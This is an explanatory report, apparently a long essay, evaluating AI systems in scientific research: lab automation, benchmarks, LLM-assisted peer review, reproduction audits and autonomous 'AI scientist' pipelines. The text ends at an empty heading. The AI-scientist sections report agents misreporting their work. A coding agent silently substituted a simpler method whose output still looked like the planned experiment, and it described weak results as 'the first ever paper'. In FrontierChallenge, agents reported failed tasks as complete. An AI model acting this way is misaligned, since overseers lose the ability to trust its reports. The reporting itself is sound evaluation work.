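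The robots worked well. They ran for 17 days and tested 353 recipes, 30% of which produced their target. Of the 36 confirmed compounds, 30 came from recipes based on the literature, so the feedback loop accounts for only six. The weak step was reading the X-ray patterns, which also determines what the loop tries next. When the software wrongly reports success, the laboratory stops working on that target, so later experiments are unlikely to expose the mistake.

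An LLM agent can also make errors when it explains its results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can follow a correct procedure, obtain a real measurement and then give an unsupported explanation for it. Repeating the measurement would not reveal this error.

### Reading everyday data

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026. The benchmark contains 100 routine tasks based on raw data, which is messier than the figures that scientists select for papers. Agents must interpret instrument readings and images of gels, bacterial plates and cells. DeepTech深科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%, both at a high reasoning setting.

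That is rapid progress between two generations of model, but the remaining errors would matter in a laboratory. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly distinguished two patterns of bands on a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, and so picked the wrong bacterial colony. In another, it missed some colonies on a plate and counted empty spots as colonies. Its total was only 12% too high because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out. OpenAI cautions that higher scores do not yet mean reliable judgement in the laboratory.

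Scientists also have to decide how strongly a set of results supports a hypothesis. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this, using EDB-Bio, a collection of 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology. For example, a hypothesis might be that a certain drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers know the answer from an experiment that the model does not see.

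The Brier score measures how accurate the estimates are. It is the average of (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 for a supported hypothesis and 0 for any other, so lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses are supported, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than that. But given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, they rated the supported one higher about three times out of four.

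The models mostly gave hypotheses probabilities that were too low. Some of this scepticism may be sensible, because most hypotheses outside a balanced test set are false. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities modestly but made their ranking worse. They also changed their estimates by more than single results justified, and the order of the results affected their answers.

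Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model on such problems and rewarded it for accurate probabilities. One version reached a Brier score of 0.177. When they left one of the three areas out of training, however, the model kept only 26% to 70% of its performance in that area. They also used a trained model to choose experiments, and report that it gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model. The trained model worked with an explicit formula for expected information, while the frontier model received only a prompt. As with Bayesian optimisation, much of the advantage may come from calculating the value of each experiment.

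### Finding equations in data

Another way to interpret data is to find a formula that fits it, as BACON did. Reddy and Shojaee warned in their survey that LLMs may recite known equations. In 2025, they and several colleagues released LLM-SRBench, a set of 239 problems designed to prevent this. Some problems rearrange a known equation into an unfamiliar form. For example, a model that remembers the formula for kinetic energy, E = ½mv², might have to find the mass from the energy and the speed. Others add invented terms to a known equation, so that no textbook contains the answer.

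The best system tested scored 31.5% for recovering the correct formula. The systems used small models such as GPT-4o mini, which are now far behind the leading ones, so this score is better evidence that memorization inflated earlier scores than of what current models can do.

### How often the loop closes

In the review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and four colleagues (2026) accept that several AI systems have produced findings that laboratories confirmed, but they call the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". Unlike a computer's check of a mathematical answer, a biomedical test is slow and expensive, and it usually settles only part of the question.

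The laboratory loops described here mostly support this judgement. Bayesian optimisers can run for hundreds of cycles, but they revise a prediction about yield within a range that people have set. The A-Lab revised its recipes but not its targets. In one project, Robin did propose new experiments in response to earlier results, though scientists carried them out.

Zitnik suggests that scientists should choose which experiments to pursue while AI continuously checks the hypotheses against the results and keeps a record linking each result to its hypothesis. Choosing experiments was the task at which the agents in LabBench did worst. The record would let outsiders count how often a result changed a hypothesis, including in unsuccessful projects.

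## Do models help to write, review and check papers?

Scientists already use models to write and review papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, cite estimates that LLMs helped 17.5% of computer science authors on arXiv with their abstracts and 10.6% of reviewers at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) with their reviews.

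It is harder to say whether this makes papers better, partly because the easiest things to check in a manuscript tend to matter least. A paper can pass automatic checks and still reach wrong conclusions. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), a team of agents writes machine-learning papers from finished experiments while automatic checks look for faults. Over five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors, and the agent responsible fixed each one. The largest group was layout faults, such as a figure printed pages away from the text that mentions it. The checks also raised eight false alarms, for example by treating a sentence that called a result *not* significant as a claim of significance.

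### The randomised trial at ICLR 2025

The evidence that models help is much better for peer review. According to Liora's *Can AI Fix Peer Review?*, ICLR received 11,603 submissions for 2025 and let Thakkar's team run a randomised trial on the reviews, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published. The model suggested improvements to reviews that people had written, and did not review any papers itself.

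The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth deleted wrong or petty ones, and a fifth put them in a standard format. Automatic tests checked, among other things, that the suggestions were constructive and did not merely repeat the review. If the suggestions failed twice, the reviewer received nothing. Otherwise they arrived about an hour after the review and cost around 50 cents. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see them, and the reviewer could ignore them.

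Before reviewing began, the team randomly divided the papers into thirds. In the first third, no reviews would get feedback; in the second, half of each paper's reviews would; and in the last, all of them would. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

| Outcome | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that the reviewer then edited | 9.4% | 26.6% of those that received suggestions |
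| Average change in the review's length | +7 words | +21 words |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's answer to it | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score after the authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The first row slightly overstates the system's effect. The 26.6% excludes 3,521 cases in which the selected reviewer received no message, mostly because the review was already good. If those reviewers edited their reviews as often as the control group did, the rate for everyone selected was about 24% and the effect was about 14 or 15 percentage points rather than 17, which is still large for an optional message.

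Reviewers who edited their reviews added 80 words on average. An LLM counted 12,222 suggestions that they adopted, out of 69,836 sent. One reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method on only one kind of visual task. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. The revised comment is easier for the authors to answer, but the extra detail came from the model.

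Two AI researchers, who did not know which reviews had been edited, preferred the edited version in 89 of 100 pairs. Thakkar and colleagues chose these pairs from reviewers who adopted most of the system's suggestions, so the figure describes the system at its best. The edited reviews were also longer, and the paper cites earlier work in which length strongly biased people judging reviews.

The trial did not measure whether criticisms were right, whether reviewers caught more errors, or whether better papers were accepted. The system rarely corrected reviewers who had misunderstood a paper, because its developers required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes the aim as improving discussion between authors and reviewers, not arguing for or against the paper. The difference in acceptance rates was not statistically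 significant. With the papers split evenly into thirds, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a modest rise. Judging whether such a rise was good would require an independent measure of the papers' quality.

### When the model writes the review

Thakkar and colleagues also describe a survey of 308 researchers who received GPT-4's comments on their own papers. Of these, 57.4% found the comments helpful, and 82.4% found them more useful than those of at least some human reviewers, which is a low bar. The same study measured how much GPT-4's points overlapped with those of the human reviewers. The overlap averaged 31% at journals of the *Nature* family, against 29% between two human reviewers, and 39% against 35% at ICLR.

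GPT-4 therefore agreed with a human reviewer about as much as another human did, but human reviewers do not agree much. When the NeurIPS conference sent some papers to two committees in 2014, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5% on average. Agreement with a human reviewer is thus a fairly weak test of a review.

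Models seem to be worst at judging merit. Zhang and colleagues complain that Evaluators are lenient, and Bao and colleagues' comparison of LLM ratings with experts' ratings also suggests this weakness. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested papers produced by agents, concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an LLM reviewer, cannot be trusted on its own.

Authors can also influence a machine reviewer without improving their work. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a test of an LLM assistant that checks the answers NeurIPS authors give on a reproducibility checklist. When testers rewrote the explanations without changing the manuscripts, the assistant's verdicts became more favourable. Good writing sways people too, but an author can try many versions on a model before submitting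 one.

### Finding mistakes in published papers

Models do better with criticisms that are definitely right or wrong. In *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated tables and contradictions, in 2,500 published papers from three leading AI venues. A second GPT-5 pass removed doubtful findings. The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. One flagged paper said its dataset had 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million.

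To see how many of these were real, team members read 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. This is the checker's precision. For recall, the share of real mistakes that it finds, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60%. Together the two rates give a rough estimate of the true number:

real mistakes per paper ≈ flagged × precision / recall = 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

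The estimate is uncertain because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and because the judges were the checker's developers. Most of the mistakes were minor. The headline shares of papers with a potentially substantive mistake, from 24% at ICLR to 36% at the journal *TMLR*, are based on the checker's own labels. It labelled 76 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, and the judges agreed on 62. If it labelled false alarms substantive at the same rate as confirmed mistakes, about two thirds of the findings it labelled substantive would be both real and substantive.

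Newer models miss far fewer errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested error-checkers on policy-evaluation papers. On the part of the benchmark with single errors, recall rose from around 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with Codex 5.6 Sol in July 2026. However, they measured precision with an earlier model, and recall alone is not enough, since a checker that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall.

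### Running the ICML 2026 papers again

Readers cannot tell from a paper alone whether its code produces the numbers it reports. In 2026, two groups used agents to rerun experiments from International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) papers.

The larger effort, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), was an open contest. It invited anyone to pick a paper, use a coding agent to try to reproduce it and publish a log of the results, which an automated judge then checked. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers were fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers, and independent teams got conflicting results on 242.

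Some attempts were very shallow. An entry titled *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* tested a claim about how a training penalty affects a model's honesty without doing any training. It compared the lengths of right and wrong answers to five maths problems, and labelled the test "toy-scale". Some of the falsifications were wrong, and the organisers withdrew one after finding that it had compared running times in different units. But authors confirmed several problems, including a flawed theorem, and started on corrections. Abid does not say how many of the contested claims the authors accepted.

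SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, had its agents review all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026, in Chinese) reports 105 completed reproductions. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight of those. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026, also in Chinese) gives those counts out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, and describes the remaining 58 as impossible to reproduce. That is too strong, since the agents could have reproduced up to 40% of the claims in any of the 58.

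Much of the shortfall came from the limits of the audit. The median paper's score rose from 28% to 30% up to 42% to 50% when SAI excluded experiments that its agents had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. Other failures came from the papers themselves. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

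In a test by Dong and colleagues at a smaller conference, most failed runs did not mean that something was wrong with the paper. Authors first declared what their code could reproduce and under what conditions. The agent then failed to reproduce 85 of 133 tables and figures, but only 17 of these failures called for any action by the authors. The others could have causes such as private data or a computation too long for the conference's budget. Three of the 48 successful runs also needed a clarification or repair.

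### How many flagged problems did people confirm?

In two further audits, people checked a sample of what the agents flagged. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) compared papers with their code. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 20 studies based on a US cancer registry, then had the agent change one reasonable choice at a time, such as which patients to include, to see whether the conclusions held.

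| Audit | What the agents flagged | Findings people checked | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Objective mistakes in 2,500 AI papers | 316 | 263 real |
| Iversen and colleagues | 609 discrepancies in 87 AI papers with code | 120 | 2 wrong, 10 trivial |
| Liu and colleagues | 55 cancer findings that another analysis might overturn | 10 | None confirmed, 1 undecided |

The agents did well on problems that a person can confirm by opening a file, but badly on those that require judging whether an alternative analysis is defensible. Although there were only ten cases, a checker with 83% precision would almost never get nine of them wrong. All of these checks start from what the agents flagged, so they don't measure what the agents missed. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing agents against reproduction problems that people had already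 raised on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### The standard set by ordinary papers

Nearly all the papers in these audits had passed human review, and SAI's were the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. Winning a prize doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct either. *Position* (2025), which argues that conferences should publish refutations, lists top papers that other researchers have publicly contested, including a winner of ICML's outstanding-paper award. GPTZero, which sells a detector of AI-written text, found 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025.

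The baseline differs by field. Liu's agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims in the cancer studies, and 60% of the failures were due to data problems, mostly missing data. Old reference data can also be wrong. 程 describes Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab, whose model predicted boiling points that conflicted with a 75-year-old database. Pios suspected the model, but checked the original literature and found that the database was wrong.

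Error counts for machine-written papers therefore mean little until someone applies the same check to papers by people. If Bianchi's checker flags five mistakes in an agent's manuscript, that is about average for a published paper in AI research. This comparison works only for mistakes of the same kind, though, because a wrong subscript and an invented experiment each count as one. In December 2026 EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reported integrity problems in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers. To interpret that figure, the researchers would need to review a similar number of human-written papers, with their code and data, in the same way.

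## Can a system carry out a whole research project by itself?

Developers have combined the tools for reading, proposing, testing and writing into single systems, usually called AI scientists, which are meant to take a project from idea to finished paper with little human direction. Most of these systems do research on machine learning, and a few of their papers have passed peer review. In September 2026 a large group of agents picked out an unusual set of virus genes that biologists are still arguing over. People made important decisions in all of these projects, and it takes some reading to find out what those decisions were.

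### The working parts

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a pipeline of six LLM agents, each running mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that pass files to one another through a shared folder. The first agent combines two published papers into a new idea, and the second turns the idea into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. The third writes a step-by-step plan, which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carries out on rented computers. The fourth checks whether the experiment really tested the hypothesis. If it did not, the fifth decides whether to revise the idea, revise the hypotheses or ask another LLM for advice. The sixth outlines the paper, and Claude Code writes it.

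Claude Science, which Anthropic offers to subscribers in beta, has a coordinating agent that starts specialist agents for individual tasks and can use more than 60 databases and connectors, according to R&D World. A reviewer agent checks citations and calculations before the scientist sees the results.

| Part | What it does | What people did in Trehan and Chopra's project |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Proposes an idea and turns it into hypotheses and tasks | Chose three fields, and picked the final ideas after asking the researchers whose papers had inspired them |
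| Literature tool | Supplies papers and searches the web | Started the system off with more than 135 papers |
| Code runner | Writes and runs the experiments | Supplied access codes and corrected its course with further prompts |
| Analyst | Compares the results with the hypotheses | Noticed faulty output that it had missed |
| Writer | Outlines and drafts the paper | Edited the draft with it in two rounds, the second to tone down its claims |
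| Internal reviewer | Scores ideas and checks results | Stopped most of the failing experiments themselves |

On the conference's required checklist, Trehan and Chopra attributed at least 95% of the experimental design, execution and writing of their successful paper to AI. This is probably a fair measure of labour, since people wrote almost none of the code or text. But picking four ideas and abandoning three took little time and largely determined whether there would be a paper.

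The reviewer often accepted the coding agent's mistakes because it read the agent's summary of its own work and ignored the raw logs. Trehan and Chopra recommend giving a reviewer the original data and forbidding it to rely on summaries.

### The AI Scientist

The best-known system of this kind is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024. Its first version started from a small working program written by people, proposed changes to it, ran them and wrote up the results for about $15 a paper. Joeran Beel and two colleagues tested it in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. It also labelled familiar techniques as new, and its manuscripts cited a median of five sources, few of them recent. Some had missing figures or placeholder text. Beel and colleagues were still impressed that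 a complete paper, however poor, needed only about three and a half hours of human work.

The second version, from 2025, doesn't need the starting program and uses a tree search. It writes several variants of an experiment, runs them, tries to repair the ones that crash, and builds further variants from those that do best. This suits machine learning, where a failed attempt uses only a little computing time, but it would be far more expensive with cells or chemicals.

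Sakana submitted three papers from the second version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Sakana pointed out that such workshops accept 60% to 70% of submissions, compared with 20% to 30% at the main conference. At the workshop rate, about two of three ordinary submissions would be accepted, so one in three is not a strong result, though the sample is too small to say that the system was below average. Trehan and Chopra note that Sakana's researchers had first picked three promising ideas from 40 that the system proposed.

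Sakana's staff later found citation errors in the papers and judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference. The successful one reported that a training technique failed to help networks combine familiar concepts in new ways. The workshop specifically invited papers on methods that had not worked as hoped.

### Four attempts, one paper

Trehan and Chopra took four ideas through their own pipeline. Two were about world models, networks that learn to predict what will happen next in an environment so that a program can plan its actions.

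| Idea | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Getting agents to cooperate with no practice together | Failed while running the experiments | The system misread the suggestions for future work in the paper it started from, and drifted from the plan |
| Planning ahead in a world model with random events | Failed at evaluation | Training timed out with 1% of the steps done, and the coding agent switched to a simpler method |
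| Training a world model with a different measure of error | Failed at evaluation | The plan assumed a fixed set of recorded data, but the method has to gather new data as it learns |
| Detecting jailbreaks from the consistency of a model's answers | Accepted at a conference | The detection method failed, and the paper explained why |

The switch in the second project is the most worrying kind of failure, because the new code ran and still looked like the planned experiment. A reader who saw only the results would not have known that the idea had never been tested. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift" and saw it in three of the four projects, usually after an error or a long wait. In one case, the system tested a hypothesis even though its baseline, the standard method for comparison, was performing 95% below its published level, so beating it would not have shown that the new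 method was better.

The coding agent also reverted to outdated software that was common in its training data, even when the instructions named a newer version. In long projects it lost earlier settings and made up new ones. In its write-ups, it described the work as "the first ever paper" in its area or a seminal contribution, whatever the experiments had shown. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training models to please users encourages this optimism.

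The fourth idea concerned jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules. It probably succeeded partly because it involved collecting and comparing answers, with no long training run that could time out. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted the resulting paper and 47 others from 254 valid submissions. Three LLM reviewers scored it 4, 6 and 4, and the human reviewer gave it a 4, a borderline accept.

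Both this paper and Sakana's reported that a method did not work. Such a result is easier for an AI scientist to produce because the idea does not have to succeed, but it is harder to trust because a method can appear to fail when the agent has implemented it badly. The Agents4Science organisers audited the code, which removes some of this doubt.

Trehan and Chopra warn that they tried four ideas, most only once or twice, which is too few to show how common each kind of failure is. They also used models from 2025. Today's coding agents probably handle long jobs and new software better, but the tendency to overstate results also appears in newer tests.

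### Kosmos

Kosmos works on real data from the natural sciences. Its developer, Edison Scientific, grew out of FutureHouse, the laboratory behind Robin. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research goal, and Kosmos repeats a cycle of data analysis, literature search and new hypotheses for up to 12 hours. Its agents record their findings in a shared, structured running summary of the project, called a "world model". This is meant to prevent the kind of forgetting that Trehan and Chopra saw. According to its developers' 2025 paper, Kosmos executes about 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers in an average run.

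Every statement in a Kosmos report links to the code or paper behind it, which makes the report easier to audit. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports:

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, which combines results into an interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
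| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Although 79% of all the statements checked were accurate, about four in ten of the interpretive ones were wrong, and scientists read a report mainly for its interpretation. Only 19 interpretive statements were checked, so the true share of accurate ones could be between about 36% and 77%. The audit checked the statements' accuracy but not their importance. Edison has acknowledged that Kosmos sometimes pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that Edison's staff often run it several times on the same goal.

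Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one long run did the equivalent of 6.14 months of their own work, on average. They made this estimate after seeing the results, and it is unclear how much time it allows for checking them. If a report contains ten syntheses and four are wrong, the reader has to examine all ten to find the errors, and an interpretation is much harder to check than a line of code.

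The developers of Kosmos present seven of its findings. Three match results in preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos did not access during the run, so they are retrospective tests. The developers consider the other four new. King's worry about indirect leaks applies to the preprints, since the underlying LLM may have been trained on them.

### What systematic tests have found

The results of case studies depend heavily on which cases the developers choose. Four recent tests use fixed tasks instead, but none covers a complete project, from choosing a question to publishing the answer.

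*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, which contains exam-style questions and simulated projects. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) focuses on data analysis, using a benchmark called SDABench. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents reach their answers. The fourth test, FrontierChallenge, gives agents raw data and requires everything a research assistant would hand in (Sina, *AI科学家会撒谎吗*, 2026, in Chinese).

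| Test | Tasks | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Discovery Evaluation, December 2025 | 1,125 questions from 43 research scenarios, and eight simulated projects | Ten, up to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | Best scores of 60% to 75%, depending on the field |
| Ríos-García and colleagues, April 2026 | More than 25,000 runs in eight domains | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B | Evidence ignored in 68% of the runs analysed |
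| SDABench, July 2026 | 527 problems with real data and 6,000 with synthetic data | Fifteen, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best score of 58% without answer options |
| FrontierChallenge, 2026 | 97 research workflows in six fields | Twelve, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 | Best system completed 20 of 97 |

The published results for the first three tests cover only models at least one generation older than those of December 2026, so current systems would probably score higher. FrontierChallenge has results for the most recent models, but it is a different and stricter test, so its results can't be used to estimate how much any model would have improved on the other three.

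The six kinds of question in SDABench differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on descriptive questions, which ask for a summary of the data, 53% on questions about cause and effect, and 35% on those that ask for a prediction. On questions about mechanism, it scored 83% when it could choose from four options and 47% when it had to produce the answer itself. Recognising the right explanation is evidently much easier than constructing it without a list of options, as a scientist starting a new project must do.

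One result casts some doubt on SDABench. A small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 5%. After training on other questions from the same generator, it scored 55%, close to the leading commercial models. Much of the gain probably came from learning how the questions are built rather than how to do science, so the other models' scores may also differ partly because some are more familiar with this style of question.

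### Why question scores do not predict project results

As one would expect, good scientific knowledge helped in several of Song and colleagues' projects. The models did well on questions about molecular properties and also at improving organic molecules. They did badly on questions about quantum information and condensed matter, and in the matching physics project all but one failed to beat a simple evolutionary algorithm.

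Two projects showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5 answered 85% of the questions on retrosynthesis, working backwards from a target molecule to ingredients that a chemist can buy. But when the models had to plan complete routes of several steps, they proposed invalid molecules or reactions so often that they did no better than older specialised software. GPT-4o did best, though it is older than GPT-5 and does not reason at length before answering.

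The reverse happened with transition-metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom. The models were poor at answering questions about the complexes' properties. But in the project, three of them needed at most 100 suggestions to find the complex with the highest polarisability (how easily an electric field distorts its electrons) among 1.37 million candidates. Picking 100 at random would have succeeded less than 0.01% of the time.

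The structure of a project explains much of this. Suppose a route has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and nobody corrects the errors, the whole route is right with a probability of

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Now suppose that a model may propose 100 molecules, a simulator tests each of them, and every proposal has only a 2% chance of being good enough. The probability that at least one succeeds is

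1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The first model would get 90% on an exam about single steps and the second 2% on an exam about single molecules, yet the second is much more likely to finish its project. The real models did better than this because they used the results of earlier suggestions to choose the next ones. Quick, reliable feedback can make up for a model's ignorance, but small errors add up over a long chain of unchecked steps. Exam questions involve neither feedback nor a chain of steps, so exam scores don't measure these effects.

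Exams also don't test whether a system can decide to abandon an approach or distrust a baseline, which is where Trehan and Chopra's system went wrong. Average scores for a whole subject hide weak spots too. GPT-5 scored 85% on retrosynthesis but 23% on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance, so a chemistry project that depends on this technique could fail.

Song and colleagues also found that the leading models tend to fail on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two of the four best models was above 0.8. Using another company's model as the internal reviewer may therefore catch fewer errors than one would hope.

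Eight projects are too few to measure precisely how well exam scores carry over to research projects, and all eight used a computer program in place of a laboratory. The top models scored below 12% on a harder set of questions, partly because Song and colleagues built that set from the 86 questions on which these models did worst.

### What agents do with their evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues wanted to know how often an agent reaches a correct final answer through bad reasoning. Some of their tasks have a set procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent has to identify unknown metal ions in a solution by adding reagents to a limited amount of sample. In another, it has to work out a hidden network of resistors by measuring the resistance between pairs of points.

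Agents scored nearly perfectly on the best-specified procedures. Even the best configuration scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the ion task and of the task of determining a molecule's structure from its spectra. Repeated success is therefore rare, since an agent that succeeds half the time gets five attempts in a row right only about 3% of the time.

The team then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of runs as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and link the steps that depended on one another. In 68% of these runs, the agent did not use some of the evidence it had gathered. In 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 71% it never updated a belief. In 26% it revised a belief after contrary evidence.

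These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison with human scientists, who also ignore measurements. Ríos-García and colleagues did not label scientists' notebooks in the same way. The agents also ignored evidence more often in tasks with a set procedure (82%) than in tasks that depend on hypotheses (60%), yet did better on the former, so some of the unused evidence may have needed no response. The labels seem sound, since two people and the model agreed on most of them in a sample of 25 runs.

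In a second, more convincing experiment, the team gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run and let them continue. One or two steps were enough to improve results on tasks with a set procedure. On the hypothesis tasks and in retrosynthesis, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution, which suggests that poor first steps were not the only cause of their failures.

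Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around a model cannot repair its reasoning. Their study found that such software explained only 1.5% of the variation in success, the figure Bisht and colleagues cite. However, it compared just two simple ways of connecting a model to its tools. It did not test a shared record like the one in Kosmos, or a tree search, so it is weak evidence against either. FrontierChallenge gives a little support to both sides. One model completed 12 of the 97 tasks with software designed for it and 10 with Claude Code, a difference that could easily be chance.

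FrontierChallenge also measured whether agents can tell when they have finished. A workflow might require working code, a table, a figure and a report that agree with one another, and it fails if any one of these is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored an average of 87.9 out of 100 but passed completely in only 20.6% of cases. In electrochemistry and environmental science, the best average score was 94.9, but no system passed any task. Many criteria need judgement, and the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the systems tested, so some of the failures may be matters of taste.

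Of the failed runs, 75.5% ended with a message that the task was complete, compared with 90.1% of the successful ones, so the message is very weak evidence of success. Its likelihood ratio, the measure that Kamitani and Shirakawa apply to convincing outputs, is 0.901/0.755, or about 1.2. For a system that completes one task in five, the message raises the odds of success from 1:4 to about 1.2:4, and the probability from 20% to 23%.

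### Anthropic's 950 agents

The most discussed case of 2026 began with a search of genetic databases. Bacteria and the viruses that infect them, called phages, contain many enzymes that nobody has studied. One family, the reverse transcriptases, copies RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use them to defend themselves against phages. CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, was also first noticed in sequence data, as an unexplained row of evenly spaced repeats.

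On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had found a family of phage enzymes next to a similar row of repeats. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents one research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents, all running Claude Mythos 5, worked without human input for 21.5 hours, over 949 sessions. One agent did each task and another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

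An agent found the new system outside its main line of analysis. It was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noted that it could see a repeat "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software would have missed the repeats, because a standard search sorts sequences by predefined features. Sequences that are unusual in other ways go unnoticed until an expert looks at them.

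The system, which Anthropic named ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, has three parts: the enzyme, a partner gene and the array of repeats. None of the arrays has the genes that normally accompany CRISPR. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that cells copy the array into separate short RNAs. In published data on one phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the array supplied up to 8% of the viral RNA a quarter of an hour into the infection, so it probably has a function.

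Nobody knows what ART does. The preprint does not show that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and the function of the partner gene is also unknown. Anthropic notes that the few known systems with the same features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to study ART, but it is not evidence that ART can do the same. Feng Zhang of MIT, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the work an exciting example of agents contributing to biology, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026, in Chinese). The developers have confirmed one prediction, that the array is active, but the important ones remain untested. Calculating a hit rate would also require following up the other 18 reports.

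### The complaint from Copenhagen

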